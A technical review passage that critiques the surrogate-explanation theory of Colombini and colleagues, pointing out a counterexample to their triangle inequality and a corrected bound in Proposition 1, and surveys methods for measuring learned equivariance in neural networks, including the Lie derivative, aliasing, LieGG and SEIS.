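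If the observer can also translate an image into its average pixel, the distance drops to 0. A surrogate that does nothing then explains the model perfectly, because the translation already computes the average. The same trick works for any non-expansive classifier. If labels are 0 or 1 apart and the observer treats any two different images as 1 apart, every classifier is non-expansive. The definitions don't discourage the trick, because translations don't add to the surrogate's complexity. A surrogate distance therefore means little without a list of the translations the observer can use.

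Suppose the only translations are identities, which leave the data unchanged, and two labels are 0 apart if they are equal and 1 apart otherwise. Then the distance h is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the classifier disagree, or 1 minus the fidelity. Training a surrogate means choosing its weights to make this share small. Colombini and colleagues note that ordinary supervised learning fits the same scheme, with the correct labels in place of the classifier's outputs.

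The distance need not be symmetric. An observer who can turn colour images into grey ones, but not the reverse, can use a grey-scale model to explain a colour classifier. The distance in the opposite direction is infinite.

### When explanations can build on one another

Colombini and colleagues state that the surrogate distance is a *hemi-metric*. This means that every model is at distance 0 from itself and that the triangle inequality holds:

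h(α, γ) ≤ h(α, β) + h(β, γ).

The inequality would allow researchers to explain a model in stages. If β is close to α, and an even simpler γ is close to β, then γ can't be far from α.

Identity translations show that a model is at distance 0 from itself. For the triangle inequality, the proof chains the translations. Let l₁ and m₁ connect α with β, let l₂ and m₂ connect β with γ, and write y = l₁(x). Comparing both ends with m₁(f_β(y)) and using the fact that m₁ doesn't increase distances gives

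d( m₁m₂f_γl₂(y), f_α(x) ) ≤ d( m₂f_γl₂(y), f_β(y) ) + d( m₁f_β(y), f_α(x) ).

Averaged over all x, the last term is the cost of the pair (l₁, m₁). The term before it causes a problem because its average over x includes only the inputs y that l₁ produces, while the cost of (l₂, m₂) is an average over all of β's inputs. In their appendix, Colombini and colleagues assume that a translation never makes a set of data more probable, but this assumption doesn't solve the problem.

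Suppose α has a single input a, while β and γ share two inputs, b₁ and b₂. Apart from identities, the only translation takes a to b₁. Let α and β always output 0, and let γ output 1 for b₁ and 0 for b₂. The translation satisfies the assumption, since a has probability 1 and b₁ has probability 1/2. Then h(α, β) = 0 and h(β, γ) = 1/2, but h(α, γ) = 1, which is more than their sum. The surrogate γ is wrong on b₁, the only input that matters for α, but h(β, γ) is only 1/2 because it averages over both of β's inputs.

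The theorem does hold if every translation preserves probabilities. For finite data, this means the same number of original inputs map to each input in the target space. Identity translations have this property, so explanations that all use the same images can safely build on one another.

### Complexity as a sum over building blocks

To measure complexity, the observer assigns a number to each building block, such as a linear layer or a ReLU. A model is a diagram of these blocks, wired in sequence or placed side by side. The model's complexity is the sum of its blocks' numbers, and wires that cross, split into copies or end add nothing to it. This sum is the parameter count if the observer assigns each block its number of adjustable weights. It is the number of nonlinearities if each nonlinearity is assigned 1 and each linear function 0.

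This complexity is a property of the diagram, not of the function it computes. The two programs for the pixel sum of a 2×2 image compute the same function but differ in complexity. For an observer who assigns 1 to each addition and 1 to each quarter-turn, adding up the pixels where they stand has a complexity of 3, while turning the image three times and adding up the top-left pixels has a complexity of 6. The observer can't use complexity to find out which program a trained network runs, because calculating it requires the diagram.

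The choice of blocks also determines whether symmetry makes a model count as simpler. A lifting layer with one 3×3 filter in four orientations has nine free weights. An observer who treats the whole layer as one block counts nine parameters, but one who treats each rotated filter as a separate block counts 36. The sum over separate blocks includes the same nine weights four times, even though someone who understands one copy of the filter understands them all.

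Colombini and colleagues say that β explains α at level ε if h(α, β) ≤ ε and β is no more complex than α. By this definition, every model explains itself at level 0, because equal complexity is enough. An observer who can't see inside α may assign it infinite complexity, and every surrogate then passes the complexity test. The definition is therefore more useful for comparing surrogates than for deciding whether a particular one is an explanation.

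### How wrong a surrogate without the symmetry must be

Suppose the classifier is invariant to a group G and the surrogate f_β is not. Let N be the number of pairs of a transformation g and an image x for which f_β(gx) ≠ f_β(x). For each such pair, the classifier gives x and gx the same label, so the surrogate must disagree with the classifier on at least one of the two images.

Let D be the number of images on which the surrogate and the classifier disagree. For each g, such an image appears once as x and once as gx. The D images therefore account for at most 2|G|D pairs, which means that N ≤ 2|G|D. Dividing by the number of images gives

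D/|X| ≥ N / (2 |G| |X|).

The surrogate's error is at least half the fraction of pairs on which its output changes. This fraction is one form of equivariance error, and researchers can compute it without access to the classifier.

Colombini and colleagues state this result as their Proposition 1, but with N/(2|G|) on the right-hand side. In the last line of the proof, they wrongly set the number of pairs (g, x) in which x is an image of disagreement equal to |G| times the surrogate distance. Since the distance is an average over images, the correct number is |G| |X| times the distance. The version in the conference proceedings, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Guidotti, Schmid and Longo), has the same formula and proof.

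A small example shows that the printed bound is false. It has two orbits of four images each under quarter-turns, and the surrogate disagrees with the classifier on one of the eight images, so its true error is 1/8 = 0.125. The surrogate's answer changes whenever a turn takes that image to one of the other three in its orbit, or one of those three to that image, so N = 6. The printed bound is 6/8 = 0.75, six times the true error. The corrected bound is 6/64, or about 0.094. With one wrong image in each orbit, the printed bound would be 1.5, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

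The corrected bound can be loose. If a surrogate gives one label to two images in each orbit of four and a different label to the other two, the bound is 0.25, but the surrogate disagrees with any invariant classifier on at least half of the images. A sharper bound comes from counting the images in each orbit that don't receive the surrogate's most common label for that orbit. A similar count gives an upper bound on the accuracy of an invariant classifier when the correct labels break the symmetry.

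The argument extends to a classifier that is only approximately invariant. If the classifier's label changes on a share s_α of all pairs and the surrogate's label changes on a share s_β, the surrogate's error is at least (s_β − s_α)/2. But a symmetric surrogate can still be inaccurate. If it gives every image the same label, s_β is 0 and the bound is at most 0, yet the surrogate may be wrong on almost every image.

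The proposition also fits poorly into the theory around it. A surrogate without the symmetry is a GEO only for the trivial group, which contains only the identity. Colombini and colleagues connect it to the classifier by a translation that leaves every image unchanged and sends every transformation to the identity. By their definition, this translation is a GEO only if no transformation changes any image (gx = x). The simplest repair is to treat the classifier as a GEO for the trivial group too, since every function is one. The counting argument then applies unchanged.

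### An experiment with handwritten digits

Colombini and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. The model to explain was a small convolutional network with 228,010 parameters that classified 97.8% of the test images correctly. The symmetry group consisted of shifts in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the opposite side.

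The equivariant surrogate compares the image with *patterns*, which are patches cut at random from training images, mostly around bright pixels. At each position, a pattern's score is 1 minus the average difference between its pixels and the pixels underneath. The surrogate keeps only each pattern's best score and computes a weighted sum of these scores for each digit. For example, the pattern (1,0) has scores of 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 at the four positions of the one-row image (0,1,0,0). Shifting the image shifts the scores, but the best score is still 1, so the surrogate is invariant to shifts whatever its weights. A user can read it as a list of pen strokes, each counting for or against each digit.

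For comparison, Colombini and colleagues trained a variant that also uses the position of each best match and is not invariant. They also trained several perceptrons, simple networks whose neurons read all the pixels at once. The table shows eight of the 18 models.

| Model | Parameters | Nonlinearities | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 228,010 | 37,578 | 97.8% | – |
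| Invariant, 500 patterns | 5,010 | 510 | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| Invariant, 170 patterns | 1,710 | 180 | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Variant with positions, 250 patterns | 8,101 | 511 | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Perceptron, 40 hidden neurons | 31,810 | 50 | 96.3% | 93.6% |
| Perceptron, 20 hidden neurons | 15,910 | 30 | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Perceptron, no hidden layer | 7,850 | 10 | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| Perceptron, 5 hidden neurons | 3,985 | 15 | 85.4% | 86.1% |

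The invariant model classifies digits well for its size. With 170 patterns, it has less than 1% of the convolutional network's parameters but is only 2.5 percentage points less accurate. The perceptron with five hidden neurons has more than twice as many parameters as the 170-pattern model and is about ten points less accurate.

However, the count of 1,710 understates the model's size. It includes the 170 × 10 weights on the best scores and ten constants, but not the pixels of the patterns, which a user has to look at to understand the model. Colombini and colleagues don't give the size of the patterns. If each were 7×7 pixels, the 170 patterns would add 8,330 numbers.

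The perceptrons need many parameters mainly because the images are large. When Colombini and colleagues reduced the images to 14×14 pixels, the perceptron without a hidden layer had only 1,970 parameters and still reached 91.8% accuracy, while the 170-pattern model fell to 93.6%. Among the smallest models, the invariant design was still clearly more accurate, reaching 91.1% with 990 parameters, compared with 86.3% for a perceptron with 1,045.

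Which model is simpler depends on the observer, by the theory's design. For an observer who counts nonlinearities, the perceptron with 40 hidden neurons is simpler than the 170-pattern model, and it also has higher accuracy and fidelity. But Colombini and colleagues themselves chose both ways of counting complexity. They didn't ask anyone which model was easier to understand or test whether the patterns helped people predict what the convolutional network would do.

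The experiment provides much weaker evidence that the surrogate explains the convolutional network. Colombini and colleagues trained all the models on the correct labels, so the surrogates learned to recognise digits, not to reproduce the network's outputs. Any two models that recognise digits well will agree on most images. Even the correct labels have a fidelity of 97.8% to the network, though they explain nothing about how it works. Agreement on the roughly 300 test images that the network gets wrong would be more informative, but Colombini and colleagues don't report it.

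The fidelity figures also conflict with the accuracies. The network is wrong on 2.2% of the test images and the 170-pattern model on 4.7%, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 93.1%, but the reported fidelity is 92.4%. The same calculation rules out the reported fidelity of seven of the 17 surrogates, so the fidelity and accuracy columns can't describe the same models on the same images.

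Taken at face value, the fidelities don't show that symmetry helps. The perceptrons with 40 and 20 hidden neurons have the highest fidelities. With 150 patterns each, the invariant model is more accurate than the variant with positions (93.7% against 92.6%) but has lower fidelity (90.7% against 91.6%).

This doesn't contradict the corrected Proposition 1, which assumes that the classifier is invariant. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, but a linear layer on top of them is invariant only if it gives every position equal weight. Colombini and colleagues didn't measure how their network responds to shifted digits. MNIST digits are also centred, so a test on the original images provides little information about shifts.

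### A protein model with 17 parameters

GENEOs have a stronger record as models in their own right. In *GENEOnet*, Bocchi, Frosini and colleagues (2022) used them to find pockets in proteins, the places where a drug molecule can bind, which should rotate with the protein. GENEOnet computes eight maps of the space around a protein, such as how strongly each point attracts fatty substances, filters each map with a kernel that has one shape parameter, and takes a weighted average. Its 17 parameters are the eight shapes, eight weights and one threshold. After training on 200 proteins, GENEOnet ranked the true pocket among its top three candidates for 94.1% of the test proteins, while each of the six rival methods stayed below 90%. In the 2025 paper, Bocchi and colleagues retrained the model on 200 random training sets. The weights for distance and for attraction to fat stayed well above zero,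 while the weight for attraction to water stayed close to it. The low weight doesn't show that water is irrelevant because, as they point out, the fat and water maps carry much the same information. They also rotated 2,000 proteins by 90° and found that GENEOnet's pockets almost always rotated with them, more reliably than those of three rivals. They tested only this angle, which maps a grid onto itself. Since GENEOnet makes the predictions itself, its weights describe the actual model rather than an approximation of another one. Its small size depends on what chemists already knew about pockets, however, and Bocchi, Frosini and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that conventional machine learning works better where such knowledge is missing.

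## Measuring equivariance when the transformation rule is assumed or fitted

The corrected bound on a surrogate's error is useful only if the classifier is at least roughly invariant, and for most trained networks researchers can establish that only by measuring it. For the final label, they can transform the image and check whether the label changes. Hidden layers are harder to measure because their values may change in an orderly way, and researchers have to assume or estimate the rule for that change before calculating an error.

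### What the size of an equivariance error depends on

The usual equivariance error for an input x and a transformation g is

E(g, x) = ‖f(gx) − ρ(g) f(x)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The pair (h, v) from the 2×2 images shows how much depends on the output action ρ. A clockwise quarter-turn of (1,2; 3,4) changes the pair from (−2, −4) to (4, −2). Under the correct rule, (−v, h), the error is 0. A researcher who expects the pair to stay the same gets a difference of (6, 2) and an error of about 6.3. A large error can therefore mean that the network lacks the symmetry or that the researcher assumed the wrong rule.

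The error also depends on scale. If a layer multiplies h and v by 10, every error grows tenfold, even if the next layer divides by 10. *REViT-v2* (2026) reports a plain mean absolute difference for an untrained network, while *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) reports a normalised squared error for both untrained and trained networks. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) expresses the error as a percentage of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. These three measures are not directly comparable.

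Normalising can also introduce distortion. Cosine similarity, a common choice, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a similarity of 0.8. Adding 10 to every number raises it to 0.996, although one vector still increases while the other decreases. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replaced cosine similarity with correlation, which subtracts each vector's mean first and gives −1 both before and after the addition. In a network they trained on small photographs, scores based on cosine similarity rose and fell with the layers' average activation (a correlation of 0.63), while scores based on correlation hardly did (0.11).

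### Fitting the rule from examples

When nobody knows the output action, a researcher can estimate it. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a matrix A and a constant list b such that

f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b

for all images x, with a separate A and b for each transformation g.

Fitting can recover the transformation rule for the pair (h, w), where w = h + v. A quarter-turn takes (h, w) from (−2, −6) to (4, 2) for the image (1,2; 3,4), and from (−2, −2) to (0, −2) for the image (0,1; 0,1). With b = 0, these two examples are enough to determine the rule, which takes (h, w) to (h − w, 2h − w). By contrast, h alone has no output action. Both images start with h = −2, but the turn changes h to 4 in the first and 0 in the second, so the best single prediction is 2, which is off by 2 for each image.

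In a real layer with d numbers, A has d² entries. Even for a 5×5 array of hand-designed edge features, A had about a million entries, and fitting them without restrictions to 1,000 photographs failed on new ones. The version that predicted best allowed only five nonzero weights per output. For convolutional networks, Lenc and Vedaldi imposed more structure with a *transformation layer*, which first moves the features to where the transformation would carry them and then mixes the channels with a small bank of filters.

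They inserted such maps into AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The lower layers process a transformed photograph, the map is meant to compensate for the transformation, and the upper layers process the map's output as usual. The table gives the share of wrong labels, which is 43% on untransformed photographs.

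| Position of the map | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Shrinking to 71% | Quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| After layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| After layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| After layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

Horizontal flips need no map, because AlexNet has already learned to be invariant to them. For vertical flips and quarter-turns, a map after the first layer removes almost all the added error, and one after the fifth layer removes about two thirds. For rescaling, the maps cut the error from 61% to between 45% and 50%, which contradicts Lenc and Vedaldi's statement that, as for horizontal flips, a map is no better than unchanged features.

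They also counted invariant channels, meaning those that a map could leave nearly unchanged without much loss of accuracy. In the fifth layer, 255 of 256 channels were invariant to horizontal flips, but only 56 were invariant to quarter-turns.

The experiment shows that a turned photograph's features still contain most of the information needed for the label, and that a linear map can convert this information into the form that the upper layers use. AlexNet itself has no such map and mislabels 75% of turned photographs, so hidden layers can be nearly equivariant in a classifier that is far from invariant. The experiment uses accuracy to measure equivariance within a single network, so it can't show whether equivariant networks are more accurate.

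The equivariance error also depends on the fitting objective. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted some maps to reproduce the features and others to produce correct labels. From the third layer on, the maps fitted to features had the smaller feature error but the higher classification error, so a small equivariance error in a layer doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network will classify correctly. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* adds the practical objections that each map requires its own optimisation and that the result is hard to interpret. Even so, researchers have since fitted linear maps of this kind to the features of sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity through a few active features at a time.

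### The Lie derivative

A fitted map covers one transformation, such as the quarter-turn. Shifts and rotations by arbitrary amounts form continuous families. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measures equivariance to a whole family using very small transformations. The method transforms the input by a small amount t, applies the network, undoes the transformation on the output and subtracts the network's output on the original input. The *Lie derivative* is the limit of this difference divided by t as t shrinks to zero.

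A layer that multiplies a one-dimensional signal x(s) by the position s outputs s·x(s). Shifting the signal to the right by t turns it into x(s − t), and the layer then outputs s·x(s − t). Shifting this output back gives (s + t)·x(s). Subtracting the original output leaves t·x(s), and its derivative with respect to t is the Lie derivative, x(s), which isn't zero because the layer treats positions differently. A layer that squares every value gives x(s)² whether or not the signal is shifted and the output shifted back, so its Lie derivative is zero.

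The *local equivariance error* (LEE) is the squared length of the Lie derivative divided by the number of outputs, averaged over the data. If the signal above has the values 1, 2 and 2 at three positions, its contribution is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A classifier's probabilities should stay the same when the image shifts, so the calculation does not shift them back. If a two-class classifier's probability of "cat" falls at a rate of 0.5 per image width and its probability of "dog" rises at the same rate, that image contributes (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25.

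If the Lie derivative is zero for every possible input, the equivariance error is also zero for every transformation that can be built from small steps, as a large rotation can. An average over upright photographs doesn't guarantee this, because a quarter-turn passes through images tilted by 30° and 60°, where the error hasn't been measured. Gruver and colleagues therefore call the Lie derivative a proxy for global equivariance. In hidden layers, they also assume that features move across the image as pixels do. Schlesinger and colleagues object that this assumption is wrong for steerable networks.

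The Lie derivative has one great advantage over other measures, which is that it obeys a chain rule. If layer h feeds into layer f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df·(Lh)(x),

where df describes how f responds to small changes in its input. Suppose h has an error of 3, and f multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds an error of 0.5 of its own. The total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, of which h contributes 0.3. This also takes care of scale, since an error in a hidden layer counts only to the extent that it reaches the output. With an older measure based on shifts by fractions of a pixel, Gruver and colleagues found that the apparent contribution of each layer depended drastically on how they normalised it.

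The contributions can cancel. If f's own error were −0.3, the total would be zero, but the paper's plots add the absolute values of the contributions and would show 0.6. These plots are better for locating sources of error than for estimating the total error.

In convolutional networks, the largest sources of equivariance error were nonlinearities such as ReLU and layers that reduce the resolution. In vision transformers, which exchange information between image patches by self-attention, the largest source was the first step, which converts the image into patches. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the error was divided among the layers in almost the same way for shifts, rotations and rescaling. Gruver and colleagues take this similarity as evidence of a common cause, *aliasing*.

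### How aliasing breaks shifts

To save computation, many convolutional layers skip positions, which breaks their equivariance to most shifts. The distance between the positions they keep is the *stride*. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) describes a detector that responds only when an object part is exactly in the centre of its view. Its responses along a row might be (0,0,1,0,0,0). With a stride of 2, the layer keeps the first, third and fifth values, (0,1,0), which sum to 1. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the responses become (0,0,0,1,0,0) and the layer keeps (0,0,0). The sum drops to 0, and a later layer that pools over all positions can't recover the lost response.

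Blurring before skipping solves the problem in this example. If each response is replaced by half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the two rows become (0,¼,½,¼,0,0) and (0,0,¼,½,¼,0). The layer keeps (0,½,0) from the first and (0,¼,¼) from the second, and both sum to ½. Azulay and Weiss prove that shifts don't change the pooled sum whenever the skipped values can be reconstructed from the kept ones. By the sampling theorem, this requires at least two kept values per cycle of the highest-frequency wave in the row.

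Faster waves turn into slower ones, which is what aliasing means. Take a row of 16 values that contains a wave with six cycles. If a layer keeps every second value, the remaining eight are identical to those of a wave with two cycles. When the input moves one place to the right, this slower wave should move half a place to the right in the shortened row. Instead it moves one and a half places to the left. Gruver and colleagues prove that for a shift in one dimension the squared length of the Lie derivative is

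(2π)² Σ_n H_n² (n′ − n)²,

where H_n is the strength of the wave with n cycles and n′ its apparent frequency after aliasing. In the example, n is 6 and n′ is −2, with the minus sign marking the reversed direction. Waves slow enough to keep their frequency contribute nothing.

Signal-processing researchers warned in 1992 that systems with convolution and subsampling could not be fully invariant to shifts. Azulay and Weiss measured the effect in modern networks by shifting 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counting how often the top label changed. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the label changed nearly 30% of the time for some networks. With ordinary crops, which are closer to the training images, the rate was between 5% and 14% for the networks in their table. They also trained classifiers on intermediate layers and found that the rate stayed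 below 5% for early layers but rose with depth.

Richard Zhang proposed the blurring remedy for modern networks in 2019. According to *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026), he split max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, into three steps: taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result, and then skipping positions. Azulay and Weiss consider such filtering a partial solution at best.

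One reason is that nonlinearities cause aliasing too, even with a stride of 1. ReLU puts a sharp corner in a smooth wave, which adds frequencies too high for the pixel grid to represent. For example, the values 1, 0, −1, 0 sample a smooth wave once per pixel. ReLU turns them into 1, 0, 0, 0, which sum to 1. Shifting the wave by half a pixel changes the samples to about 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, and after ReLU their sum is 1.41. A shift by a whole pixel only reorders the four samples, so tests with whole-pixel shifts miss this error.

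*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) directly tests whether aliasing causes a network's sensitivity to shifts. A small vision transformer gave the same label to 83.7% of photographs after random whole-pixel shifts and to 82.0% after half-pixel shifts. An alias-free version reached 99.2% and 98.7%. A third version, built with an earlier method called APS, reached 100% for whole-pixel shifts but only 87.5% for half-pixel shifts. Aliasing therefore accounts for most of this network's sensitivity to shifts. Removing it barely changed ordinary accuracy (70.5% instead of 70.4%), but raised accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift for each photograph from 50.9% to 69.9%.

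### A survey of 410 models

Gruver and colleagues computed the local equivariance error (LEE) for 410 pretrained classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks built from perceptrons. More accurate models had clearly smaller errors for shifts, rotations and shearing, and larger models tended to have smaller errors too. Trained transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, although only convolutional networks have shift equivariance in their design. At equal accuracy, the architectures did not differ significantly.

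Some comparisons come closer to experiments. Zhang's blurring reduced the error of ResNet-50, but more parameters, more training data or a better training procedure had equal or larger effects in other models. One such procedure relied on mixing pairs of photographs, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

None of this shows that equivariance makes a model accurate. Model size, training data and augmentation can improve both equivariance and accuracy, and some of the correlation follows from arithmetic. A model that labels 90% of photographs correctly, and 90% of their shifted copies, must give the same label to both images in at least 80% of pairs. If both accuracies are 60%, the minimum is 20%.

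Confidence may also contribute, because the LEE uses the model's probabilities. With two classes, a small change in the underlying score changes the first class's probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Because the LEE squares the change, a model at p = 0.99 has an LEE more than 600 times smaller than one at p = 0.5, even if their scores are equally sensitive to shifts. Gruver and colleagues found a similar trend when they counted changed labels after ten-pixel shifts, which doesn't use probabilities directly. But a confident model's label is also less likely to change, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of confidence.

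The models were also less equivariant on less familiar images. For both convolutional networks and transformers, errors were larger on ImageNet's test photographs than on its training photographs, and larger still on medical images. Azulay and Weiss had similarly concluded that augmentation teaches a network invariance only for images much like those in its training set.

### Which training choices affect hidden layers

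Bruintjes and colleagues measured symmetry inside networks by transforming the image, correlating each channel's new feature map with the transformed original maps of all channels, and keeping the best match. A channel whose best match is itself is invariant, while one that matches another channel may belong to a family of rotated copies. This amounts to fitting a very restricted output action, in which each channel has a single partner. The pair (h, v) is exactly equivariant, but only v would get the maximum score, because a quarter-turn replaces v with h but h with −v, which correlates negatively with v.

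Bruintjes and colleagues compared six ImageNet models, which they acknowledge is a small sample. The models' ranking by accuracy agreed somewhat with their ranking by shift equivariance in the early and middle layers, and almost perfectly with that in the final layer. For rotation, the rankings agreed little before the final layers. A rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and two of the six are versions of the same architecture. The near-perfect agreement in the final layer may also reflect the arithmetic link between accuracy and consistent labels.

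Their training experiments provide better evidence, though about what causes equivariance and not about what it does for accuracy:

- Training on random crops, or with a broader set of augmentations called RandAugment, increased shift equivariance from the middle layers onward. Horizontal flips had no significant effect, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, slightly reduced it in the middle layers.
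- Widening a network reduced shift equivariance in its hidden layers but left the final invariance the same. More channels mean more chances of a good match by accident, which would push the score in the opposite direction, so the measure itself is unlikely to have produced this result.
- Training on randomly rotated digits made no visible difference to rotation equivariance until the late layers. Even with upright digits, early layers contained many channels that matched rotated versions of one another.

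The second result seems to conflict with Gruver and colleagues' finding that larger models are more equivariant. But Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance at the output, mostly for ImageNet models, whereas Bruintjes and colleagues found the effect of width in the hidden layers of networks trained on much smaller images. Comparisons between architectures also depend on the layer. In the early and middle layers, the convolutional networks scored higher than the transformer for both shifts and rotations, but after the final pooling the transformer had the highest rotation score of all six models.

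### Recovering a symmetry that nobody specified

All these measurements begin with a transformation the researcher has chosen. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates which transformations leave a trained network's output unchanged. It looks for a *generator*, a matrix A such that each point x starts to move in the direction Ax. Repeating this small movement produces a continuous family of transformations.

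Suppose a network has learned to compute F(x, y) = x² + 4y², and let A have rows (a, b) and (c, d). The point (x, y) then moves in the direction (ax + by, cx + dy), and the output changes at the rate

2x(ax + by) + 8y(cx + dy).

For an invariant output, this must be zero at every data point. The point (1, 0) gives a = 0, the point (0, 1) gives d = 0, and (1, 1) then gives b = −4c. The only generator, up to scale, therefore has rows (0, −4) and (1, 0). It moves points along the ellipses on which F is constant. If F were x² + y², the same calculation would give b = −c, which gives the generator of rotations.

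With a real network, the equations have no exact solution. LieGG collects them in a matrix with one row per data point and uses a singular value decomposition to find the generator that changes the output least. Moskalev and colleagues report the *symmetry variance*, which is the average squared rate at which the output still changes under this generator, and the *symmetry bias*, which is the distance between this generator and the nearest generator of the true symmetry. For images, they allow only 2×2 matrices acting on pixel coordinates, so the method can find rotation, scaling and shearing about the centre but not shifts. It also can't find reflections, because a reflection can't be built up from small steps.

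On randomly rotated handwritten digits, a six-layer perceptron learned a generator close to rotation. A two-layer perceptron with a quarter as many parameters learned one that also scaled and sheared the digits. Neither network was fully invariant even to its own generator.

Across perceptrons with one to five hidden layers and 40,000 to 200,000 parameters, accuracy had a correlation of −0.49 with symmetry variance and −0.31 with symmetry bias. The labels in this task don't depend on rotation, so a better classifier should be more invariant. But symmetry variance accounts for only about a quarter of the differences in accuracy (0.49² ≈ 0.24), and some networks with different symmetries were equally accurate. Networks with more parameters also tended to have lower symmetry variance and bias, so size may explain part of both correlations. Symmetry variance also depends on the scale of a network's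 output, and dividing the output by 10 divides the variance by 100.

Moskalev and colleagues also trained the first three layers of a seven-layer perceptron separately before the rest. This made the hidden layers more invariant to rotation and their generators more accurate than ordinary training did, but the final layer had about the same symmetry either way.

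## Measuring equivariance without knowing the transformation rule

Training evaluates only a network's final output, so when the input is transformed, a hidden layer may rotate its features, swap them, flip their signs or mix them in any way that the next layer can undo. The measures in the previous section assume a rule for these changes or fit one. Some newer measures test only whether a layer's values before and after the transformation are related closely enough for a rule to exist.

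### Which rules a hidden layer can follow

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) proves that if a network's output is equivariant and its weights are *identifiable*, every layer has an output action. Weights are identifiable if the only other weights that give the same function differ from them by changes in one layer that the next layer reverses, such as renumbering the neurons. The theorem also covers networks with unused or duplicate neurons, if the weights are identifiable once those neurons are removed.

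The earlier network that gets the pixel sum from two row sums is invariant even though its hidden values have no output action. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because quite different weights, such as a single neuron that adds up all four pixels, give the same output. If we apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity, to the two hidden neurons, the network is no longer invariant. Its output is tanh 2 + tanh 0 ≈ 0.96 for (1,1; 0,0) but 2 tanh 1 ≈ 1.52 for the turned copy (0,1; 0,1).

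The theorem doesn't determine the output action, but the type of layer limits what it can be. In a Tanh layer, a transformation can only reorder neurons and flip their signs. In a simplified attention network, it can reorder the attention heads and apply any invertible linear map to each head's output, although identifiability is still mostly a conjecture for such networks.

Deep ReLU networks are also an open case, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Two neurons with opposite weights can therefore pass a number through the nonlinearity unchanged, and the layer then does not have to follow a simple transformation rule. GELU satisfies the same identity. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small perceptrons to reproduce photographs, with an extra penalty if mirroring the input did not mirror the output. They then fitted the best linear rule for each layer. After the first nonlinearity, the relative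 error was 0.029 with Tanh but 0.40 with GELU. One linear layer later, where the network can combine the opposite pairs, the GELU error fell to 0.11. When they replaced the first layer with one that had eight attention heads, mirroring a photograph roughly mirrored most heads' attention patterns and also swapped two of the heads.

### SEIS: positions as features

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) compares a layer's feature maps for an image with those for its transformed copy. It treats each grid position as a feature and each channel of each image as an observation. A batch of 100 images in a layer with 64 channels and an 8×8 grid therefore gives 6,400 observations of 64 features. If transforming the image only moves the feature maps around the grid, it rearranges the 64 features in the same way for every observation.

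The calculation has three steps:

1. A singular value decomposition compresses each of the two data sets, keeping the directions that account for 99% of the variance.
2. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum w₁ of the original features and a weighted sum v₁ of the transformed ones that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
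3. The *equivariance score* is the average correlation ρᵢ over all r pairs, and the *invariance score* also requires the two weighted sums to use the same positions:

S_equiv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ, S_inv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

Suppose turning an image 90 degrees clockwise turns its 2×2 feature map the same way. The top-left value moves to the top right, so the weights (1,0; 0,0) select it before the turn and (0,1; 0,0) select it after. The selected values have a correlation of 1, and the two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0. Repeating this for all four positions gives an equivariance score of 1 and an invariance score of 0.

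The invariance score is not always well defined. If the four positions are uncorrelated and vary equally, the pixel sum, the diagonal difference, h and v are an equally valid set of weighted sums. The first two keep the same weights after the turn, apart from a sign, while the cosines for h and v are 0, so the invariance score is 0.5. The printed formula also compares the weights in the compressed coordinates, which the decomposition computes separately for each data set, so a pure quarter-turn of the feature maps can score 1. Since Lin and colleagues report low scores for rotations, their software presumably converts the weights back to grid positions before comparing them.

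They checked the method by transforming the feature maps of a convolutional layer directly. Unchanged maps scored close to 1 for both equivariance and invariance, and random maps scored close to 0. With shifts, rotations, rescaling or all three combined, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score fell sharply.

### Depth, decoders and augmentation

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on small photographs. The equivariance score fell with depth from about 0.9, while the invariance score rose from about 0.1 to 0.3. Both scores settled within the first ten of 200 passes through the training data. The test transformations were mild, with rotations up to 15°, shifts up to 5% and rescaling up to 10%.

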